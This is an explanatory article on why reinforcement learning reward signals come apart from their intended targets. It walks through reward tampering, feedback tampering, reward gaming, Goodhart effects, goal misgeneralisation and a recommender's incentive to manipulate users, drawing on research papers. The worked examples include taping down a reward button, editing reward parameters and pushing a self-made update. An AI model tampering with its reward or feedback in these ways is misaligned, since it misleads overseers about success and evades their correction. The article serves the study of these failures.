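# Why reinforcement learning agents separate their reward signal from what it is meant to track

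## How reinforcement learning turns outcomes into a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and the learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Nobody has to demonstrate the right behaviour. The method has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and developers now use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

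The reward signal is a number that the program is trained to raise. The people who set up the training rarely care about the number for its own sake. They care about the intended target, which is some state of the world that the number is meant to measure, such as a patient's recovery or a piece of software that works. Sensors, human judges and computers turn that state into the number. A program that gets good at raising the number may find ways to do so without achieving the target, and the number then stops carrying information about the target. How likely this is for a given kind of system depends on exactly what the algorithm maximises and how facts about the world are converted into the number.

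### Agents, policies and expected reward

In an article for The Decoder, a news site about AI, the researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to a population of patients to cure as many as possible. Giving a treatment is an action, and a cure is a reward. The doctor doesn't know at first which treatment works better, and can find out only by trying both on the patients.

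The learner is now called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera frame, and takes an action, such as sending a voltage to a motor. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is always a single number. The state of the environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. A chess program observes the whole state, while a robot with one camera observes only part of it and must infer the rest. The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing actions. It sets the probability of each possible action given what the agent has observed.

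*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example throughout. An agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and part of the grid is a goal area. The state is the position of every object. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there, so the agent receives 1 at every step while two diamonds and one rock are in the area.

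Since an action now can affect rewards much later, the agent's score has to cover the whole run. The standard objective is the expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} R_m \,\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $m$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows policy π. A policy that collects a total of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected total of 5, so it beats a policy that collects 4 every time. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the total. At γ = 1, the formula is a plain sum, the form Everitt and colleagues use. At γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the agent has no reason to prepare for later ones.

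The rewards $R_1$ to $R_m$ are the only facts about the world that enter this formula. The intended target, whether it involves diamonds or patients, affects the score only through those rewards.

The objective for language models has the same form. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training where exact answers are missing, the policy is the language model, the action is the text it generates in reply to a prompt, and the quantity to maximise is the expected reward for that text. Where a task has a reference answer, the natural reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code, can also supply the reward. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and according to *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) it has become the dominant way of applying reinforcement learning to language models because its reward signals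 are so simple. Some verifiers check for an exact answer match, some run a generated program in an isolated environment, and some use a second AI model to rate how closely a generated picture resembles a target.

### Planning with a model, and learning from past reward

An agent can reach a high expected reward in two different ways. In the first, the policy is a large set of adjustable numbers, typically the weights of a neural network. The agent acts and receives rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Such a policy need not contain any representation of reward, since the algorithm applies the reward from outside the policy during training. After training, the policy can run without any reward.

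On the second route, the agent plans using a model of the world, which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from a given series of actions. Before acting, it predicts the total reward for many candidate series and then begins the best one. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give the example of a health assistant that might recommend either a local gym or a podcast. Its model would predict the user's heart rate and sleep after each recommendation, along with the reward. An agent can learn such a model from its own history. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes this as ordinary prediction from data, in which the agent fits a model to its past actions, observations and rewards and uses it to forecast the results of other actions.

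A policy shaped only by past reward responds differently from a planner when a source of reward the agent has never tried becomes available. The policy has no particular tendency towards the new source unless it resembles something that was rewarded before, so the agent has to find the new behaviour by chance first. A planner will take an untried action at the first opportunity if its model predicts that the action will produce reward.

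The distinction between the two is less clear for very capable systems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to goals of many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if no one built one in, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can reach, the more accurate the model has to be. The proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and can observe its environment in full. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. These theorems establish that such agents have a model of their environment, but not that they habitually choose actions by their predicted reward.

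### From the apricot to the number

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, has an example plain enough to follow all the way through. The designers of an agent want it to put one apricot on a plate. A video camera points at the room, and a human observer presses a button whenever there is an apricot to be seen on the plate. Suppose that the observer watches through the camera, so that the causes form a single line:

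1. An apricot lies on the plate.
2. Light from the plate reaches the camera, which turns it into a grid of pixel values. The image depends on the apricot, and also on the lighting and on whatever stands in front of the lens.
3. The observer looks at the image and judges that it shows an apricot. A tired observer, or one who cannot tell an apricot from a small peach, may judge wrongly.
4. The observer presses the button, which closes an electrical circuit.
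5. A computer registers the closed circuit and writes a 1 into the place in its memory from which the learning algorithm reads the reward. While the button is up, it writes 0.

The designers care about the first item on this list, but the algorithm receives only the last. It has no information about what led to the 1, so a 1 that began with a ripe apricot changes the agent's policy in the same way as a 1 that began with someone leaning on the button.

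A line of notation makes the dependence explicit. Let $e$ be 1 if an apricot is on the plate and 0 if not, and let $u$ stand for everything else that the links depend on: the view from the camera, the observer's attention, the wiring. The reward is then some function of both,

$$r = g(e, u),$$

and under the ordinary conditions that the designers have in mind, which we can write $u_0$, it happens that $g(e, u_0) = e$. As long as those conditions hold, learning to make the reward 1 is the same thing as learning to put an apricot on the plate, as Arbital points out. But the agent's actions can affect $u$ as well as $e$. It might make a cheap imitation that fools the observer, for instance, or get control of the button.

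Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward process" for everything that turns a state of the world into a reward signal. The reward function is the part of this process that converts some input into a number, and it is a rule or program that usually runs on a computer near the agent. In the apricot set-up, the reward function simply returns 1 when the button is down and 0 when it is up, so nearly all of the conversion happens earlier, in the camera and the observer. If the designers replaced the observer with an image-recognition program, that program would make up most of the reward function, but the chain from the state of the world to the reward signal would be no shorter.

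A cause of the reward is proximal if it is close to the agent's input in such a chain, and distal if it is further back. The terms are relative, so the camera image is distal compared with the button press but proximal compared with the apricot. Cohen takes them from what philosophers call the problem of distal content, which asks how a mental state can be about a distant object when only nearby events reach the mind. Distal causes affect the reward only through proximal ones, so controlling a proximal cause is enough to determine the reward. Someone who tapes the button down fixes the reward whatever happens to the apricot, while someone who glues the apricot to the plate does not, because the button can still change the reward.

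Animals also have a chain of this sort, and in 1954 two psychologists intervened near its end. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats would keep pressing a lever just to receive a brief pulse of current to one region of the brain, as NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* recounts. In later experiments, according to Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, rats preferred the current to food to the point of starvation. The word wireheading, an older and looser name for an agent's taking control of its own reward signal, comes from these electrodes by way of science fiction.

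### Why the chain cannot be removed

In chess, designers can avoid the links between outcome and reward by giving the algorithm the target itself. The board position is already data in the computer's memory, and a few lines of code can check it for checkmate, so the program computes the outcome and doesn't need a report of it. Cohen notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, likewise has a model of its game from the start, and that designers can give an agent the code for its environment whenever the environment is this simple. The number that records a chess program's win is still stored in physical memory, but moving pieces on a simulated board gives the program almost no way to affect that memory except by winning.

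Checking answers in mathematics comes close to the chess case, since the model's answer and the reference answer are both text and a computer can compare them exactly. A match is very nearly the target if the designers want correct final answers, but less so if they want sound reasoning, because a lucky guess can also produce a match. Unit tests leave a wider gap between the reward and the target, because users want software that works in every situation they will meet, and a test suite covers only the ones its author thought of.

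The physical world has no code that an agent could be given, so a computer has information about an object such as an apricot only because something physical put it there. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) isolates this point with a thought experiment about a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box is infallible, which removes the usual worries about measuring the wrong thing, but the agent still has to receive the number. Someone points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and a wire carries the result to the agent, so the reward still depends on the camera.

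The agent is also in the same world as that camera. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen, with an agent that is part of the environment it acts on and has no such separate input and output channels. Reinforcement learning textbooks place the reward computation outside the agent and stipulate that the agent cannot change it at will. This condition more or less holds by construction in a simulated game. In a room with a robot arm, a plate and a button, engineers have to make it hold, and an arm that can move fruit can probably also press the button.

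Cohen addressed the question of why developers don't simply state an agent's goal in words. He said nobody had shown where a sentence such as "make the world better" would go in a program that selects actions, although he did not think it impossible. Language models now act on written goals every day, which partly answers him. The sentence enters as part of the observation, but when developers use reinforcement learning to make a model follow such sentences, something still has to score whether it did. *Soft-SVeRL* starts from the difficulty that many instruction-following tasks have no single exact check, and a response may meet some of the requirements and miss others. The score then comes from a grader, either a person or a program, which is one step between the outcome and the reward.

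Silver and Sutton object to rewards from experts who judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent that learns from such judgments cannot discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" signals that measure consequences, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate. This is an improvement because the reward no longer depends on experts who don't know the outcome. But the heart rate still comes from a device on the user's wrist, and the carbon dioxide level from an instrument. Silver and Sutton also suggest that users report how satisfied they are, so that the reward function can adapt and correct its errors, but those reports also have to be sent to the computer.

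Practical constraints can also add a step between the outcome and the reward. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) presents LM2LM, a system that trains a language model to propose improvements in how developers build language models. The target is a real gain in performance, but measuring it requires an expensive training run for each proposal, which is far too slow to provide a reward at every step. LM2LM therefore rewards the gain predicted by a second, learned model, and periodically runs some of the experiments to recalibrate that predictor. The other proposals are not tested, and their reward is the gain the predictor computes from the proposal.

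## What it means for a reward signal to come apart from its target

A reward signal decorrelates from its intended target when the two are no longer statistically linked under the behaviour the agent adopts. A chain of causes between the target and the reward does no harm by itself. For example, the predictor in LM2LM can give useful rewards to untested proposals as long as high predictions tend to go with real gains. The problem arises when they no longer do, which the agent's own behaviour can cause.

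### Correlation under a policy

Let $B$ be the target and $R$ the reward signal. The agent's policy π affects how often each combination of the two occurs, so their correlation needs the policy as a subscript:

$$\rho_\pi(B,R) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(B,R)}{\sigma_\pi(B)\,\sigma_\pi(R)}$$

The covariance in the numerator is the average of the product $BR$ minus the product of the two averages, and each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. A correlation of 1 means $R$ rises in a straight line with $B$. A related quantity, mutual information, is the average number of bits an observer learns about $B$ by reading $R$. It is zero exactly when $B$ and $R$ are independent.

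That subscript means that whether a signal tracks its target depends on the agent's behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The target is a short total commute for everyone, and the reward is the average speed of the vehicles. While the autonomous cars drive much as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely and the average rose, while drivers on the ramps stood still indefinitely. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the simulator computed average speed correctly throughout and only the policy changed.

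### A worked example

Suppose that in the apricot set-up, someone else puts an apricot on the plate on half of all days, at random, so $B$ is 1 or 0 with equal chance. Each day, the agent tapes the button down with probability $p$, without looking at the plate. $R$ is 1 on days with tape and equals $B$ on all other days.

The reward is always 1 when there is an apricot, so the average of $BR$ is 1/2. The average of $R$ is 1/2 for the apricot days plus $p/2$ for the days with tape and no apricot, which makes $(1+p)/2$. The covariance is therefore

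$$\mathrm{Cov}(B,R) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+p}{2} = \frac{1-p}{4}.$$

A variable that is 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise 0 has variance $q(1-q)$. That gives 1/4 for $B$ and $(1-p^2)/4$ for $R$, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations leaves

$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)/4}{\sqrt{1-p^2}\,/\,4} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1+p}}.$$

| Probability of tampering | Mean reward | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of an apricot when the reward is 1 |
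|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | undefined | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row the reward never varies, so its standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The covariance and the mutual information are both zero, and seeing a reward of 1 does not change an observer's even odds. At every lower value of $p$, a reward of 0 proves that the plate is empty, but zeros become rarer as tampering increases.

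The correlation falls as a side effect of the agent maximizing its mean reward. The mean reward rises with $p$ because taping the button yields a 1 more reliably than leaving it alone. If taping subtracted $c$ from the reward each time, the mean reward would be $1/2 + p(1/2 - c)$. For any $c$ above 0.5, the best policy would then be to leave the button alone, and the correlation would stay at 1. Decorrelation therefore occurs when the best available way to get the signal bypasses the target.

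A constant signal doesn't prove tampering, however. An agent that fetches an apricot every day also receives 1 every time, so its correlation is undefined too. To tell the two agents apart, someone would have to remove the apricot and check the reward, which drops to 0 for the agent that fetches apricots but stays at 1 for the agent that always uses tape. In general, removing the apricot lowers the mean reward by $1-p$. Correlation is a good measure of this dependence only if the target varies for reasons outside the agent's control, as it does in the example.

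### Two formal definitions of reward hacking

Most formal work in this area asks a different question, which is whether raising the signal makes the outcome worse. It compares a proxy reward, which the developers use in training, with a true reward, which would score the target exactly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

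$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If no such pair exists, moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. If the proxy gives reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. But this holds only if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If it can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and clean nothing else, it averages 0.5 on both rewards.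 Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. This is because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small shift in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and the set of all policies includes one that makes that shift.

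Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy reward, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small shifts in every direction. For any true reward and nearly any finite list of policies, however, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this second theorem, which also requires that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line.

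The same paper extends the idea to agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Even if the reward function is perfect, such a model can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model is equivalent to the real dynamics or assigns every policy the same value. Limiting the choice to a finite set of policies does not, in general, prevent it.

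Skalse and colleagues' definition counts every possible reversal, including many that no training run would reach. They concede that it may be too strict, and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and there would be no need to prevent that if it happened. Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the definition cannot distinguish a fairly good proxy from a very poor one.

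Laidlaw and colleagues set out to fix this by tying both the proxy and the harm to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving such as human driving. A reward function is a proxy, in their sense, if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

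$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

They tested the definition in five environments. Besides the traffic simulator, these were a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, a simulator of diabetes patients whose proxy puts the price of insulin first, a language model, and a small grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. The tomato robot's proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. For the language model, a larger and more robust scoring model stood in for the true reward. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and in all five, optimising it made the true reward fall:

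| Environment | True reward of base policy | After optimising the proxy | Best result with a penalty for leaving the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column comes from training that subtracts a penalty for visiting states and actions the base policy rarely visits, or, for the language model, for writing text it would rarely write. Laidlaw and colleagues derived one version of this penalty from a theorem that says how much a past correlation is worth:

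$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward, and the first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, each in units of its spread under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's state and action frequencies differ from the base policy's. A gain in proxy reward guarantees a gain in true reward only if it exceeds the last term, which grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy. The theorem also requires that the new policy never visit anything the base policy never visits. So if the base policy never tampers, the theorem does not cover a policy that does, even if proxy and true reward were perfectly correlated under the base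 policy.

Other researchers have used the definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a training method on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards are not hackable under this definition, which it calls less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

Neither definition covers the agent that tapes the button down every day. The apricot appears on half of all days whatever the agent does, so every value of $p$ has the same true reward. The signal and the true reward therefore never put two policies in opposite orders, and no policy has a lower true reward than the base policy, although the signal has lost all its information. The designers would still be misled, because they would read a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 50%.

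Tampering does harm when it replaces useful work. Suppose the agent can either search for apricots, which puts one on the plate on 80% of days, or use the tape, which leaves one there on only 50% of days. Searching earns 0.8 on both rewards. Taping earns 1 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward, which is now a reversal under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, taping is hacking if the base policy is an agent that finds apricots on 60% of days, but not if it is an agent that does nothing. They included the base policy so that not every mediocre result would count as hacking, but whether a result counts then depends partly on which base policy the designers choose.

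### Noise, extreme values and interventions

A measure can also fail without the agent interfering with it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that measures fail under pressure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they divide these effects into four kinds.

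The regressional kind comes from noise. If a score is the sum of the goal and an independent random error, then the highest scorers are partly lucky. When the goal and the error have the same bell-shaped spread, someone who scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point above average on the goal. Selecting for high scores still improves the goal, but by less than the gain in score. Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest kind to handle, because ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

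The extremal kind occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the relationship was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design range. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur, determines whether pushing the measure further merely stops helping or does damage.

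Causal Goodhart effects come from intervening on the system by taking control of a link between the goal and the measure. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register makes them useless as a measure of learning. The taped button is another example. Before the agent touches it, the signal matches the target exactly, so there is no noise to correct for, and the reward is always 0 or 1, so there are no extreme values either. A sharper camera or a more careful observer would not help, because the tape acts on a later link in the chain. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that a causal failure does not require any uncertainty or any mistake about how the system works.

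The fourth kind, adversarial, involves a second actor with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A reinforcement learning agent fits this pattern if we treat it as an actor separate from its designers. The designers attach a reward to a measure, and the agent then changes some cause of the measure that they had assumed was fixed, so the mechanism is still causal.

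### When the signal is right and the agent is wrong

An agent can also go wrong when its reward signal tracks the target perfectly. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles to collect a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

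*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper attributes the difference to skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent ran past coins that were not in its way.

This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent learned to pursue something that went together with reward in training, and kept pursuing it after the two had separated. The reward signal still tracked its target throughout. If the game had kept giving rewards during the test, the agent would have received 0 in every level where it missed the coin. The CoinRun agent therefore misses both the target and the reward, whereas the agent with the taped button receives a high reward without advancing the target.

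Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list goal misgeneralisation with reward tampering and reward gaming as synonymous or closely related terms. That usage obscures how differently goal misgeneralisation responds to more varied training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level afterwards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that training gives no signal against heading for the corner in levels where the best way to reach it is also a best way to reach the coin. Levels that separate the two do give that signal, because going for the coin earns more reward. More varied kitchens don't correct an agent that has discovered the tape, because using the tape earns more reward in all of them.

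### Removing one bias from a reward model

Developers who notice that a reward favours the wrong thing usually try to patch it. Much language model training relies on a reward model, a program that learns from human judgments to predict how highly people would rate a response. Reward models often give longer responses higher scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this as an example of a causal Goodhart effect. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training a language model with it then makes answers longer without making them better. The obvious patch is to subtract points for length.

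Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what this patch does to a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the model four times at each setting:

| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
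| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean confidence the model states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and it would have looked successful to anyone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy. But the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose by more than half. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy about the same as in the original model, so the penalty caused the change.

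Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and cutting hedges is also an easy way to save tokens, so removing the reward for length pushed the model towards confident wording. They did not directly measure whether confident wording earned the trained model more reward. The experiment used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and trivia accuracy varied a good deal across the four runs at the highest penalty (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52).

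A proof supports the wider claim. Developers normally check a patched reward model on a fixed collection of responses, but training moves the language model towards responses that may be rare in that collection. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases with the same patch, rewards and collection, differing only in the language model's starting policy. Any score computed from the collection is the same in all four, even with access to the true reward. After training, the first case is a clean success, the second an improvement that also shifts some other bias, the third a harmful substitution and the fourth an overcorrection.

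The same gap appeared when Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. When they pooled the responses to all prompts, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The same-prompt correlation is the one that matters when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers to a question.

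Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias-removal studies, and none reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. Twelve measured an improvement in the trained model's responses but did not report what happened to a stated set of other biases. Lamparth and colleagues propose collecting responses from a model trained with the bias-removal patch and from one trained without it, then comparing the two on true quality and on other features such as confidence and flattery. This comparison can rule out a replacement bias only among the features that researchers measure.

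## Where between the world and the reward an agent can intervene

A patch to a reward model changes one link in the chain between the world and the reward signal. An agent may be able to affect other links, such as the camera, the people who give feedback or the memory that stores the score. Everitt and colleagues worked out which of these links a reward-maximising agent could have a reason to change. They used causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent controls, what it observes and what its reward depends on.

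### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are decisions, where the agent chooses an action. Diamond nodes are utilities, which here are the rewards, and the agent tries to maximise their expected sum. Round nodes, called chance nodes, stand for everything else, such as the position of a rock or the image from a camera. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another. Dotted arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent knows when it chooses, and its policy can depend only on those.

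Such diagrams began as a way to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them instead to predict the behaviour of a system trained to maximise some objective. One of their examples is a recommender, a program that picks posts for a user and receives a reward for each click. The posts affect clicks in two ways:

$$\text{posts} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{user's opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

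The designers want the program to find posts that suit the user's interests, but it can also get clicks by changing the user's opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could get more clicks.

An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning that the arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the reward. The agent cannot change a variable that no path from its decisions reaches, such as the opinions the user held before seeing any posts. And if no path leads from the variable to a reward, changing it gains the agent nothing. For example, the posts may keep the user up late, but if tiredness has no effect on clicks, tiring the user is only a side effect.

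*Agent Incentives* makes the idea of a means to reward precise with a hypothetical comparison. Let $X$ be the variable and $U$ the total reward. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if $X$ took the value that some alternative decision $d$ would give it, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, given what it knows when it chooses, every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

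$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

Suppose the best policy shows inflammatory posts and gets clicks on 15% of them. Suppose also that the same posts would get clicks on only 10% if the user were as calm as neutral posts would leave them. Then the policy earns part of its reward by angering the user.

If users clicked equally often in either mood, the averages would be equal and the incentive would vanish. The diagram would look the same, because an arrow only means that one variable may affect another. *Agent Incentives* includes a proof that, in a diagram with a single decision (which can be the choice of a whole policy), a path through $X$ exists exactly when some choice of numbers for the arrows would create the incentive. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are. Because the presence of a path doesn't prove that the incentive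 exists, Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to show that a motive is absent.

Designers can use the rule to check a redesign. For example, the recommender's reward could instead be the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The user's changed opinions would then no longer be on any path to the reward. But this conclusion holds only if the diagram is correct. If the model learned from clicks that earlier posts had influenced, changes in opinion would still affect the reward, and the diagram would be missing an arrow. Causal diagrams also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in them.

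An agent can also have a reason to influence a variable for the information it carries. If the variable affects the rewards only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) illustrates this with a fitness tracker. An agent may have a reason to change the user's physical activity directly, but it would influence the step count or the tracker's firmware only to get better information.

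### Changing the reward function

Everitt and colleagues first consider an agent whose actions can affect its own reward function. They write $S_t$ for the state at step $t$, $A_t$ for the action, and $\Theta^R_t$ for the reward function's parameters, the settings that determine how it converts a state into a number. The settings that the designers intend are $\Theta^R_*$. The observed reward and the intended reward are then

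$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_*).$$

An action can raise the next observed reward by two paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$$

The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving the state, because users benefit from the state and rarely from the parameters themselves.

Anyone who relies on a reward function assumes, for example, that the agent leaves the code alone and does not interfere with the people who correct it. Reward-function tampering occurs when the agent makes one of these assumptions false, for instance by altering the code or its output. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a specific sequence of moves, and a capable agent could potentially use it to set its own score.

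The agent might also interfere with the human feedback that trains or updates the reward function, which is called feedback tampering. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could design its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid has a version with both possibilities. It contains a user and two parameter tiles, and the observed reward is

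$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. A visit to the user corrects it. The designers assume the agent will not walk around the user, which would be feedback tampering, and will not step on the parameter tiles.

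An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1, then collects rocks as well as diamonds. The arithmetic is easy to check for a grid with one diamond and one rock:

| Situation | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | +1 | The rock | 1 | −1 |
| After visiting the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
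| After tampering | +1 | +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |

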